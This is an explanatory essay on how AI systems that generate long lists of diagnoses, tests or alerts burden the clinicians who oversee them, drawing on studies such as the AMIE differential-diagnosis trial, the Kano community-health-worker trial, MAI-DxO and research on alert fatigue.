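# Hidden costs when AI expands the options a human overseer must evaluate

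## Long lists of options and the person who must judge them

In most workplaces, human oversight of AI means that a person reviews what a system proposes and decides what happens next. Many systems now propose several options at once. A language model, a program that writes text in reply to a request, can produce ten possible diagnoses, a dozen plans or five versions of the same code in less time than a person needs to check one. A longer list is more likely to contain the right answer, but it also gives the person responsible for the decision more work and more room for error.

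*Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) includes a sample answer from AMIE (the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a diagnostic language model from Google, to a request for the ten most likely diagnoses. Four are cancers of the white blood cells that can show in the skin: mycosis fungoides, Sézary syndrome, adult T-cell leukaemia or lymphoma, and a catch-all entry for other skin lymphomas. The other six are eczema, psoriasis, lupus, a severe reaction to a medicine, an excess of the white blood cells called eosinophils, and graft-versus-host disease, in which transplanted immune cells attack the body.

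Suppose a clinician receives this list for a man with a red, itching rash over most of his body. She would have thought of eczema and psoriasis without it. She can all but rule out graft-versus-host disease by asking whether he has ever had a transplant. Checking for the drug reaction takes longer, since she needs a history of every medicine he started in the past two months and blood tests of the liver and kidneys. A routine blood count will show whether his eosinophils are high, but high eosinophils also fit the drug reaction and some of the lymphomas, so the result may leave several diagnoses possible. The usual antibody test for lupus comes back positive in a fair number of healthy people, and a positive result would lead to more tests. To check for the cancers, she has to take a skin biopsy and send it to a pathologist, who may be unable to tell an early lymphoma from eczema and may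 ask for a new sample in a few months.

The ten diagnoses are her *option set*, meaning the diagnoses, plans, recommendations or drafts that a person has in front of her for one decision. She is the *overseer*, who must judge the AI output and is responsible for the decision. Doctors call a list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms a *differential diagnosis*, or differential. An option's *verification cost* is the time and effort she needs to find out whether it is sound, which here ranges from a single question to repeated biopsies. A *false lead* is a wrong option that takes time, tests or treatment to rule out. *Coverage* is the share of cases in which the right answer is somewhere on the list. *Option-set expansion* is growth in the number of options per decision that happens because an AI system can generate them easily.

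### Explanations, actions and alerts

A differential diagnosis is a set of competing explanations. Usually one of them is true and evidence can show which, so a test that confirms one rules out most of the others.

It is harder to choose between rival actions that way. A programmer with ten AI-written versions of a function may find that six work, and so may an officer with ten AI-drafted plans, a situation the US Air Force has tried out in experiments. The overseer then can't pick the best one from test results alone. They have to compare the working options on several criteria at once, such as speed against risk, or brevity against ease of later repair, and reasonable people will weigh those differently.

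Alerts and separate recommendations arrive one after another. A hospital pharmacist sees a warning about two drugs that interact, deals with it, and sees the next one. Each warning gives her only two options, to act or to dismiss it, but every extra warning adds another decision. She has limited time and attention for all of these decisions in a working day, so a hundred extra warnings can burden her at least as much as a hundred extra lines on a list.

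### Why people want long lists

A doctor cannot order the test for a disease she has not considered. Stopping at the first plausible explanation is a familiar error in medicine, called premature closure, and a list that includes less obvious diagnoses is a natural remedy.

Longer lists also have an advantage in coverage, the share of cases in which the right answer is on the list. Adding an entry never removes the right answer, so coverage can only rise or stay level. If C(n) is the coverage of the first n entries and each case has one right answer, a list of n entries contains n − C(n) wrong ones on average. Since C(n) cannot exceed 1, nearly every entry added beyond some length is wrong. That length depends on how hard the cases are and how well the system ranks its answers.

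### The AMIE study

McDuff and colleagues measured, or came close to measuring, both sides of this on real cases. They used 302 reports of clinicopathological conferences at Massachusetts General Hospital, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* between 2013 and 2023. In these conferences an expert reasons aloud towards a diagnosis in a difficult case, and the report ends with the confirmed answer. Twenty US internists, with a median of nine years' experience, read the cases with the ending removed. Two internists worked on each case, and each first wrote a differential of three to ten entries unaided. One then revised it with search engines and the usual medical references, while the other could use AMIE as well. Nineteen specialists, who had the full report but did not know where each list came from, graded the results.

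Top-1 accuracy is the share of cases in which the right diagnosis is listed first. Top-10 accuracy, or coverage, is the share in which it appears anywhere in the list of ten.

| Who made the list | Right diagnosis first | Right diagnosis anywhere on the list | Mean number of entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians without help | 15.9% | 33.6% | 6.4 |
| Clinicians after ordinary search | 24.3% | 44.5% | 6.9 |
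| Clinicians after using AMIE | 25.2% | 51.8% | 7.6 |
| AMIE alone | 29.2% | 59.1% | 10 |

AMIE did improve coverage. With AMIE, clinicians added the right diagnosis to their lists in 73 cases where it had been missing, compared with 37 cases with search. The right diagnosis dropped off the list in 11 cases with AMIE and 12 with search. The specialists also judged the AMIE-assisted lists more comprehensive and more appropriate than those from the search group.

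The first column of the table is less encouraging, because clinicians put the right diagnosis first about as often with AMIE (25.2% of cases) as with search (24.3%). Almost all of AMIE's advantage over search came from correct diagnoses further down the list, which clinicians had written down but did not favour. Whether such a diagnosis helps a patient depends on what the doctor does next.

The figures for AMIE alone allow a rough count of false leads. Its first entry was wrong about 2.4 times for every time it was right. Entries two to ten together raised coverage by 29.9 percentage points and added about 8.7 wrong entries per case, or some 29 wrong entries for each additional case covered. This is an upper limit on false leads, because a competent doctor would dismiss many of the 29 at a glance. To check that AMIE had not won merely by writing more, McDuff and colleagues also cut each AMIE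 list to the length of the clinician's list for the same case, typically about six entries. Coverage was 59.4%, level with the full ten, which suggests that the last few entries contributed almost nothing.

Clinicians using AMIE listed the correct diagnosis in about 22 fewer cases than AMIE did alone, a gap of 7.3 percentage points. In interviews, clinicians described discarding suggestions that they thought were wrong or irrelevant, and McDuff and colleagues think this filtering could explain the gap. They also point to anchoring, in which an earlier suggestion sways a person's later judgement. The clinicians tended to hold on to their own first list, and having to write it before they saw AMIE's may have strengthened that tendency. Overseers are supposed to filter suggestions, but here the filtering seems to have sometimes removed the right answer along with the wrong ones. The 22-case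 gap is not an exact count of such mistakes, because the clinicians questioned AMIE in a chat and may have received different answers from those in its standalone lists.

### What newer systems do

These scores are old for this field. They first appeared in a preprint, *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023), and Google built this version of AMIE on PaLM 2, a language model from the same year. In *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), a later AMIE that can also interpret images was more accurate than primary care physicians at every list length from one entry to ten. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024) reports that OpenAI's o1-preview listed the right diagnosis in 78.3% of 143 cases from the *New England Journal* conferences and put it first in 52%.

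The more often a system's first answer is right, the less the rest of the list can add. *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025) reports that AMIE's first answer was correct in 83.0% of eye cases and that its first three included the correct answer in 92.0%, so later entries could add at most eight points. The cases differ too much between these studies to establish a trend, but a list of ten is easier to justify for a system whose first answer is right in 29% of cases than for one whose first answer is right in 83%.

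Microsoft's MAI-DxO works through a simulated case by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that it scored 83% on very hard cases from the same journal, against 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. According to *顶刊给“AI医生”正名*, by the Chinese technology column 字母榜 (2026), one component keeps only the three most likely diagnoses and reorders them as evidence comes in, another chooses at most three tests per round, and a third argues against the leading diagnosis. An earlier preprint on the system, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), reported higher accuracy than off-the-shelf models at less than half the estimated medical cost. A system can evidently score well without giving the doctor a long list.

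One would expect a list of possible diagnoses to be most useful for rare diseases. In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025) gave CaBot, a system running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the referral letters of 72 patients who had gone undiagnosed despite extensive investigation. CaBot named the specific disease or gene in 63.9% of cases and put the right diagnosis first in 48.6%. Nearly all the benefit of the later entries came from the 46 patients for whom specialists had only a leading hypothesis. CaBot named the specialists' candidate for 33 of these patients and ranked it first for 21. For the 26 patients whose diagnosis the investigators later established, CaBot named the diagnosis 13 times and ranked it first 12 times, so the rest of the list helped with one patient.

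Whether a list includes the right diagnosis also depends on how much is known about the case. Buckley and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 model 377 published cases one event at a time, asking for up to ten diagnoses after each event. After the first event, when a doctor has most reason to keep an open mind, the list included the right diagnosis in 27% of cases. By the fifth event, accuracy had risen by 28 percentage points.

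### When the list is too narrow

The AI lists discussed so far have been broad, but Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) found the opposite problem in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*. They tested 21 general-purpose models on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each case unfolded in stages, with questions at each stage about the differential (the list of possible diagnoses), the tests to order, the final diagnosis or the treatment. Every model reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when it had all the information, according to *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, a summary from Mass General Brigham, the hospital group where Rao works. The models often failed more than 80% of the questions on the differential. Rao and colleagues argue that clinicians preserve uncertainty and refine their lists as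 they learn more, whereas the models "collapse prematurely onto single answers".

The 80% failure rate reflects a strict scoring rule, under which a model passed a question only if it named every correct option and no incorrect one. One wrong extra failed a differential just as one omission did, so the rate doesn't show whether the lists were too long or too short. On the study's more lenient measure of accuracy, models scored about 21 percentage points lower on differential questions than on final-diagnosis questions, a clear but much less dramatic gap. Rao and colleagues left the models' optional reasoning settings off. They also had no clinicians take the same test, so nobody knows how a doctor would have scored under that rule.

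Other evidence supports their reading. Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026), in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, had 32 models work through 20 blood-cancer cases in which the model had to request each piece of information. All 32 scored lowest on differential reasoning, with a mean of 43.6%, compared with 66.6% for the diagnosis itself. In the final round, the models requested only about a quarter of the available information. When a model's first diagnosis was wrong or only partly right, its final diagnosis was also wrong or only partly right in 65.6% of cases. The stronger models did better. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, corrected seven of its eight early errors.

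A result from emergency medicine seems to point the other way, but I see no real contradiction with Rao and colleagues. The published version of the o1-preview study, as summarised by the medical reference service epocrates, covers 76 emergency department cases. At first triage the model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67.1% of them, against 50.0% to 55.3% for physicians, and its lead was largest when the least information was available. Rao and colleagues instead asked whether a whole set of candidates matched an answer key.

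The emergency study measured whether the list included the true diagnosis or something close to it. A model can beat physicians on that measure and still fail the stricter one, which the physicians might fail too.

AMIE's lists were probably broader than those in Rao's study partly because of how the requests were worded. McDuff and colleagues asked AMIE for ten diagnoses and told it to cover many distinct possibilities, while Rao and colleagues used the manual's questions as they stood. *Cracking the code*, which compares expert case conferences with a diagnostic tool called Isabel Healthcare, suggests that unfiltered patient records may also lead the tool to a broader or less accurate list. Designers and users therefore largely choose how long a list is, and they can make it too long or too short. A single confident answer is quick to check, but it doesn't alert the overseer to a disease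 the system left out.

Clinicians in the AMIE study took 7.3 minutes on average to revise their lists with AMIE and 7.2 minutes with search, and McDuff and colleagues concluded that the tool did not seem to add inefficiency. This supports offering longer lists, but it leaves out most of the work of checking the diagnoses, because the task ended when the clinician had written down her list. Nobody took a biopsy, waited for an antibody test or explained to a patient why he needed a second test. To conclude that better coverage leads to better decisions, one has to assume that a person can judge many options about as well as a few.

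## Extra tests and treatments

A listed diagnosis does little harm until the doctor acts on it. Lupus is one of the ten diagnoses on the list for the man with the itching rash. His doctor thinks it unlikely, but the antibody test needs only one more tube of blood, so she orders it. The result is weakly positive. He almost certainly doesn't have lupus, but she can't easily ignore an abnormal result in his record, so she orders more specific antibody tests and refers him to a rheumatologist. The rheumatologist repeats some of the tests, finds nothing definite and asks him to come back in six months. If his joints also ache, he may leave with a prescription for hydroxychloroquine, a lupus drug that can damage the retina over years of use and so requires regular eye checks.

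Doctors call this a cascade. Each step follows sensibly from the one before, so it is hard to say where anyone should have stopped, and the first test may be the cheapest part. Ganguli, Lupo and colleagues (2019), in *Prevalence and Cost of Care Cascades After Low-Value Preoperative Electrocardiogram for Cataract Surgery*, studied one common example: older Americans who had a heart tracing before cataract surgery, an operation so minor that guidelines advise against the tracing. About 16% of those patients went on to further tests, visits or treatments that the tracing could have set off. The researchers estimated that the tracings cost the US Medicare programme about $3.3 million a year and the follow-up care about $35 million.

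### Why a named disease seems more likely

A doctor orders a test when a disease seems likely enough to be worth the trouble. Anything that raises her estimate therefore makes a test more likely, and simply reading the name of the disease can do that. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained why in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description A has a support, s(A), which is roughly the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is then

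P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)].

If A covers two separate possibilities, A1 and A2, then under the theory s(A) ≤ s(A1) + s(A2). Spelling out the parts, which Tversky and Koehler called "unpacking", can bring more evidence to mind but never takes any away.

Suppose the doctor weighs eczema, with a support of 6, against "something else", with a support of 4, and so puts eczema at 60%. A list then splits "something else" into a drug reaction (3), a skin lymphoma (3) and any other cause (2). Her estimate for eczema drops to 6/14, or 43%, although she has learned nothing new about the patient. She now puts lymphoma, which she had hardly considered before, at 21%, which is more than enough to justify a biopsy.

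In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues found the effect in practising doctors. They gave 59 physicians at Stanford the case of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half divided 100% between gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" 50% on average. The other half, whose form listed three more diagnoses, gave those three and "none of the above" a combined average of 69%, although these four options cover exactly the same diseases as "none of the above" on the shorter form. In a second experiment, physicians in Tel Aviv read about a man who had had a heart attack, and each judged the probability of one of four possible lengths of survival. The four average probabilities added up to 164%, when they should have added up to 100%.

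Unpacking isn't necessarily harmful. A doctor who is too sure of eczema ought to lower her estimate, which is the usual argument for a broad list. The effect also depends on what the list names. In *Typical Versus Atypical Unpacking and Superadditive Probability Judgment*, Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) found that people thought a death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" less likely than a death from "disease". The unusual examples seem to have narrowed what people thought of. The pull towards extra tests should therefore be strongest for plausible entries in the middle of a list and weaker for exotic ones at the end.

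### How false positives add up

A test's specificity is the share of people without the disease who get a negative result. At a specificity of 95%, one healthy person in twenty gets a false positive. Suppose that a patient has none of the listed diseases, that the doctor tests for n of them, and that the tests err independently. The chance that all n come back negative is 0.95 multiplied by itself n times, so the chance of at least one false positive is

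1 − 0.95ⁿ.

If each test has a 5% false positive rate and errors are independent, a healthy patient has a 14% chance of at least one false positive from three tests and a 34% chance from eight. Errors in tests on the same blood sample often occur together, which lowers both chances. The average number of false positives stays at 0.15 per patient for three tests and 0.4 for eight.

Positive results are also less trustworthy further down the list. A test's positive predictive value is the share of its positive results that are correct, and it depends heavily on how common the disease is among the people tested. Suppose a test detects 90% of true cases and has a specificity of 95%. If 200 of 1,000 patients have the disease, the test gives 180 true positives and 40 false ones, so 82% of the positives are correct. If only 10 of the 1,000 have it, the test gives 9 true positives and about 50 false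 ones, so 15% are correct. A well-ordered list puts the least likely diseases last, so a positive result for the eighth entry is much more likely to be false than one from an equally accurate test for the first.

A careful doctor can avoid much of this by testing for the most likely disease first and stopping if the result is clear. She can also confirm every positive with a second test before acting on it. If the second test has the same specificity and its errors are independent of the first test's, the chance of a false diagnosis among eight diseases falls from 34% to 2%. The patient still has to go through the second test, and follow-up was the expensive part for the cataract patients.

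### Plans for visits where doctors ordered no tests

AI systems do not seem to share this restraint by default. Dvir Aran, Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and colleagues gave 24 of them the notes from 200 real clinic and emergency visits in the United States and compared their plans with what the treating physicians had written. Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026) reports that the AI plans cost an average of $314 a visit at Medicare prices, against $97 for the physicians' plans. Extra tests and specialist referrals each made up about half the difference. The systems built for medicine were no more restrained than the general ones.

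The physician had ordered no tests in two-thirds of the visits. According to TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* (2026), the general-purpose systems added tests in 45% to 79% of those visits, depending on the system. They mostly chose routine panels such as a blood count, a metabolic panel, cholesterol, thyroid and blood sugar. A comprehensive metabolic panel contains 14 measurements, and laboratories usually set the normal range of each to cover 95% of healthy people. If the measurements were independent, about half of all healthy patients would have at least one value outside its range. Doctors rightly ignore most such values when they are only slightly off, but someone still has to check each one and decide whether it matters.

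Some of the extra orders were good ones, as TechTarget also reports that nearly a fifth of the AI plans included guideline-recommended orders that the physician had left out. The comparison may also be somewhat unfair to the AI systems, since a written note leaves out much of what a doctor sees and hears, including reasons not to test. When Aran and colleagues told the systems to be cost-conscious, or even extremely unwilling to spend money, the plans became cheaper but still cost more than the physicians'.

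No doctor had filtered these AI plans. The excess would matter less if the clinician reading them dropped the unnecessary suggestions.

### The trial in Kano

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested that filter on 660 patient visits at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. The overseers were 21 community health workers, who have a three-year diploma and often act as the main provider where there is no doctor. Each worker examined a patient and wrote a plan with a diagnosis, tests and prescriptions. A large language model (LLM) then commented on the plan, and the worker could revise it. Next, one of eight physicians assessed and treated the same patient without knowing about either plan. The health workers placed no real orders, and no patient received care on the model's advice.

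Earlier trials of this kind, including one in Kenyan clinics, had doctors judge the quality of care from the notes afterwards. In Kano, the physician who had just examined the patient rated both versions of the plan without being told which was which. For the first few weeks, a software error always put the unassisted plan first, so Abaluck and colleagues used only the ratings from later visits. Research staff also offered patients with relevant symptoms laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia, which showed who actually had these conditions.

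Abaluck and colleagues had written the prompt to discourage excess testing. They instructed the model to recommend tests only when critical to the diagnosis or treatment, and to open with two or three short sentences. The model still made 3.75 recommendations per patient. The workers followed about a third of them, and changed the tests in 33% of their notes, the diagnoses in 41% and the prescriptions in 54%. They reported in 95% of visits that the model had helped them give better care.

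The effect on testing differed by disease. The table shows how many tests each plan called for among patients whose true condition was known. A "negative test" here means a test for a patient who tested negative or had no relevant symptoms.

| Condition | Negative tests: worker alone | Negative tests: worker with AI | Negative tests: physician | Cases caught: worker alone | Cases caught: worker with AI | Cases caught: physician |
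|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 300 | 278 | 129 | 13 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| Urinary tract infection | 25 | 38 | 11 | 2 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Anaemia | 37 | 60 | 16 | 4 of 49 | 5 of 49 | 4 of 49 |

With the model's help, the workers planned 22 fewer negative malaria tests, 13 more negative urine tests and 23 more negative anaemia tests. None of the changes in cases caught was statistically significant. In total, negative tests rose from 362 to 376 and detected cases from 19 to 20, so the advice mostly moved tests from one disease to another. The physicians planned fewer than half as many negative tests as the workers and caught 16 cases. The fall in malaria testing is the least certain of these results, because it was smaller and no longer significant in the visits after the software error.

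In the one malaria case that dropped out, the model had told the worker to make sure the malaria test was positive before starting treatment, but the worker deleted the test and kept the drug.

The value of the added tests depended on the disease. Of 15 extra urine tests, including some with no recorded result, one was positive. That is slightly better than the rate among all the patients screened, and Abaluck and colleagues think it could be good value at 50 cents a test. The 27 extra anaemia tests also found one case (3.7%), compared with about 11% among patients screened for anaemia. Testing 27 of those patients at random would probably have found more cases.

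The workers were poor at sorting good advice from bad, particularly about tests. Abaluck and colleagues used GPT-5, a later language model, to label each recommendation as helpful if it would bring the worker's plan closer to the physician's and unhelpful if it would move it further away. Overall, 53% were helpful, 35% were unhelpful, and the rest were unclear. For laboratory tests, 40% were helpful and 53% were unhelpful. The figures imply that workers followed about 48% of the helpful test suggestions and 45% of the unhelpful ones, so they hardly filtered them. They did better on general advice to patients, where 75% of the recommendations they followed were helpful, compared with 57% of all those they received.

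The physician's plan is an imperfect standard because the physicians missed 45 of the 49 anaemia cases. But their direct ratings support the same conclusion. They judged 0.08 tests per patient to be of no likely clinical use in the unassisted plans and 0.102 in the assisted ones, an increase of about a quarter. They also found slightly fewer missing medicines and care instructions in the assisted plans. About 64% of the unassisted plans had at least one error in their view, and the model's help did not significantly change that share.

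Three senior doctors from a teaching hospital, however, rated the assisted plans clearly better. They reviewed the notes for 59 patients, selected mainly because the physician had seen serious harm or a large difference between the two plans. Much of the disagreement concerned high blood pressure. The model's advice to workers was often to treat it, although the model's instructions described it as a low priority, to be addressed only with signs of severe heart disease. The teaching-hospital doctors may have been right about the long-term risk, or the physicians may have known that these patients had come about something else and would not keep up the treatment.

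Better notes would solve only part of the problem. When Abaluck and colleagues reran the model with the physician's record of symptoms instead of the worker's, its test recommendations moved closer to the physician's choices, but it still made more than one recommendation per patient that would have widened the gap.

The extra tests did not clearly lead to extra treatment. The share of patients with the wrong treatment for one of the three conditions stayed at about 7%, partly because most workers wrote plans that made treatment conditional on a positive result. This prevents a cascade after a negative test but not after a false positive, and the trial couldn't have followed such a cascade because it involved no real orders. The workers also knew that researchers were watching them and had no patients pressing them for a drug, so ordinary practice may be less disciplined.

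### Paying attention to the cost of a test

Results from Microsoft's MAI-DxO suggest that an AI system can do better when designed to weigh the price of each test. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), a cost-optimised version scored 81% on the difficult simulated cases in the study, published in *Science* in October 2026. This was two points below the main version, at less than half the estimated cost of the comparison systems. Physicians without reference materials scored 22%.

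The dollar amounts below come from the 2025 preprint *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, so they describe an earlier version. In both MAI-DxO rows, the underlying model was OpenAI's o3, which appears on its own in the second row.

| Who worked on the case (2025 preprint) | Correct diagnosis | Estimated cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians, without reference materials | 20% | $2,963 |
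| o3 with no cost controls | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO, cost-aware | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO, set for maximum accuracy | 85.5% | $7,184 |

On its own, o3 spent more than two and a half times as much as the physicians. The cost-aware system was about as accurate as o3 and cost 69% less. Since both used the same model, the saving must have come from the way Microsoft organised its work. One of the system's simulated doctors proposes cheaper alternatives and vetoes expensive tests that are unlikely to reveal much. Another looks for tests that distinguish between the leading diagnoses, since one such test can replace several that each check for a single disease. Returns diminished quickly at the most accurate setting, which gained 5.6 percentage points for $4,787 more per case, or roughly $85,000 for each additional correct diagnosis.

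The comparison with physicians is weaker than the comparison between the two AI set-ups. The physicians were generalists facing cases that would normally go to specialists, and King and Nori (2025) note in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that they had to work without colleagues or textbooks. A doctor who gives up early also spends less, so the physicians' bill would probably have been higher if they had solved more cases.

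The costs are estimates. Microsoft counted each visit as $300 and priced the tests from one large US health system's 2023 list. A language model with access to the full case file supplied test results on request. If someone ordered a test that the published case didn't mention, the model generated a result consistent with the rest of the case. An unnecessary test therefore added to the bill but was unlikely to produce a false positive that sets off a cascade. King and Nori acknowledge that their costs leave out many downstream factors. These omissions probably understate costs most for whoever orders the most tests, so the true saving from the cost-aware version may be larger than the table shows.

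### When suggestions add tests and when they remove them

Breast screening provides evidence from real patients over a longer period. In the late 1990s, US clinics began to use computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram (a breast X-ray). The radiologist read the images first and then looked at the marks. *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton, Taplin and colleagues, 2007) examined the records of some 222,000 women screened between 1998 and 2002 at 43 US facilities, seven of which adopted the software. At those seven, specificity (the share of mammograms from women without cancer that were correctly read as negative) fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and the number of biopsies rose by about 20%. The number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms hardly changed, from 4.15 to 4.20.

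A recent Swedish trial had a much better result. Gommers and colleagues (January 2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening …*, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with AI or to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% for ordinary screening, with no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but this difference could be due to chance. Earlier results from the trial showed that radiologists had to do 44% fewer readings with AI.

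Modern software is far more accurate than that of 1998, which probably explains much of the difference. Radiologists also used it differently. With the older software, they reviewed its marks in addition to doing a complete reading. They were not supposed to dismiss their own findings because the software had left them unmarked, so its advice could only increase the number of women called back. The Swedish system gave each mammogram a risk score. Most women had a low score and one radiologist read their images, while two still read those of the highest-risk group. The AI helped decide which images needed closer attention, and radiologists had fewer routine images to read.

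The same distinction helps to explain the results from general medicine. Physicians had ordered no tests in two-thirds of the visits in the US comparison, and in those visits an AI suggestion about testing could only add one. In Kano, the workers had planned malaria tests for more than half of their patients, so there were many to remove, but they had planned anaemia tests for only about one in eleven. The model's instructions were to recommend a malaria test only if nothing else explained the fever, and to test for anaemia in anyone with chronic tiredness or dizziness, which are common complaints. Those instructions probably account for some of the shift from malaria tests to anaemia tests.

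A general request for restraint had a limited effect in both studies. The clearer savings came from systems whose specific job was to remove tests or readings, such as MAI-DxO's cost-checking role and the Swedish risk score. An assistant that only comments on a finished plan will usually add tests unless the plan already contains too many. The Kano workers accepted bad test suggestions almost as often as good ones, so they would have done little to prevent unnecessary tests.

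## Alerts that people stop reading

The health workers in Kano followed too much of the model's bad advice. An overseer can also make the opposite mistake and stop reading advice that would have helped. Hospital staff, who see this problem with bedside alarms and drug warnings, call it *alert fatigue*. People respond less to warnings as the total number or the share of useless ones rises.

The definition covers two mechanisms, overload and learned discounting. In overload, a clinician with ten minutes for a patient can't deal with eight warnings, even if all eight are right, because they exceed her review capacity (the number she can properly judge in the time). In learned discounting, if nineteen of her last twenty warnings were pointless, she has good reason to expect the same of the next one, and dismissing it unread saves time.

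The two problems also have different remedies. Longer appointments help an overloaded clinician but do little for one who has decided that the alerts are worthless. Replacing bad alerts with the same number of good ones should eventually restore the sceptic's trust, but it leaves the overloaded clinician as busy as before. Removing useless alerts helps both, so it is good general advice, but if it works, the clinic still won't know which problem it had.

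### How an accurate detector produces mostly false alerts

The positive predictive value of alerts (the share that are correct) falls when the condition is rare, just as it does for laboratory tests. It depends on the detector's specificity, its sensitivity (the share of true cases it flags) and the condition's prevalence (the share of patients who have it):

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)].

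Suppose an AI system checks every visit at a group of clinics for meningitis, with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Among 10,000 visits, 20 patients have the disease. The system flags 19 of them, along with 499 of the 9,980 patients who don't have it. Only 19 of the 518 alerts are correct, a positive predictive value of 3.7%. There is a 47% chance that a clinician's first 20 alerts are all false, and by then she has probably decided how much to trust the system.

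Better sensitivity would barely help, because even if the system caught all 20 cases, only 3.9% of its alerts would be correct. Raising specificity to 99.8% would cut false alerts to about 20, so roughly half of all alerts would be correct. An AI system that monitors for hundreds of rare problems therefore needs a very low false alarm rate for each one.

Whether it is reasonable to ignore such alerts also depends on how serious the condition is. If each alert takes two minutes to check, the clinics spend about 17 hours to find 19 patients, or 55 minutes per patient. That is little time to spend finding a case of meningitis but a lot for a mild vitamin deficiency, a difference clinicians will miss if they consider only how often the alerts are wrong.

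### Repeated reminders in primary care

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, looked for these mechanisms in the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. The records, from 2010 to mid-2013, included about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines and cancer screening, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. Each year, the typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders and accepted 19% of them, and received nearly 1,000 drug warnings and accepted almost none.

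Clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them, with acceptance 30% lower for each additional reminder. If the same relation held within a single visit, the expected number of accepted reminders would be proportional to n × 0.7ⁿ⁻¹ for n reminders. That gives 1 for one reminder, 1.4 for two, 1.47 for three, 1.37 for four and 1.2 for five. Past about three reminders, each new one would reduce the total accepted, and the median clinician in the study already received 3.2. This calculation assumes that the extra reminders caused the lower acceptance, but clinicians who received more reminders may also have had more complicated patients.

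About a quarter of the reminders were repeats, meaning the same clinician had already seen the same reminder for the same patient that year. Acceptance also fell as repeats became more common, by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in their share. Clinicians who had dismissed a reminder the first time dismissed 88% of its repeats, while those who had accepted it dismissed 52%. Clinicians seem to have learned to discount repeats, since a doctor who decided in January that a reminder didn't apply to a patient rarely has reason to change her mind in March.

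The evidence on overload is harder to interpret. Acceptance did not depend on how many patients or visits a clinician had in a year, but clinicians with more visits may work more days, so annual counts are a poor measure of how much time they have for each patient. Ancker and colleagues also tested whether alerts lose their effect as people get used to them. Of six new reminders, only the one for flu vaccination had acceptance that peaked early and then declined, and patients who came late in the season had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. But Embi and Leonard (2012), whom they cite, found that the response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

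More recent hospital research describes similar behaviour. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of sensors that track patients continuously, covers 48 studies that examined alerts. Thirty reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive and four mixed. Nurses ignored alarms that could have signalled that a patient was getting worse, and staff on some wards turned alarms off. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, some staff reported no fatigue because they had already stopped relying on the alerts, so a survey that measured only fatigue would miss the problem.

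### AI Consult in Nairobi

Older alert systems apply fixed rules to a limited set of problems. A language model can generate warnings about any part of any visit, so it can produce many more of them. Penda Health, a network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, has tried two ways of delivering these warnings. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and an internship and often work without a doctor to consult.

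The first version of AI Consult, which Penda introduced in February 2024, gave feedback only when an officer clicked a button to ask for it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Penda's quality team scored 100 of the tool's responses from 1 to 5, giving 85 of them a 4 or 5 and none below a 3. Yet officers used the tool in only about 60% of visits, and in many cases they did not act on correct advice. Alert fatigue is a poor explanation, because the officers had asked for the advice themselves.

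The second version, from January 2025, runs in the background. Each time the officer finishes a section of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, OpenAI's GPT-4o reviews it and rates it green, yellow or red. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a window that she must acknowledge before going on, though she can still keep her plan.

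Penda spent much of its effort deciding when a red alert should appear. In early tests, the system raised one for many gaps in a patient's history. The gaps were real, but filling them all would have changed the whole way officers took a history. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) reports that the system also flagged missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda doesn't routinely take. At first, when no alert appeared, officers sat waiting in case one was coming, so Penda added the green tick to show them when to move on.

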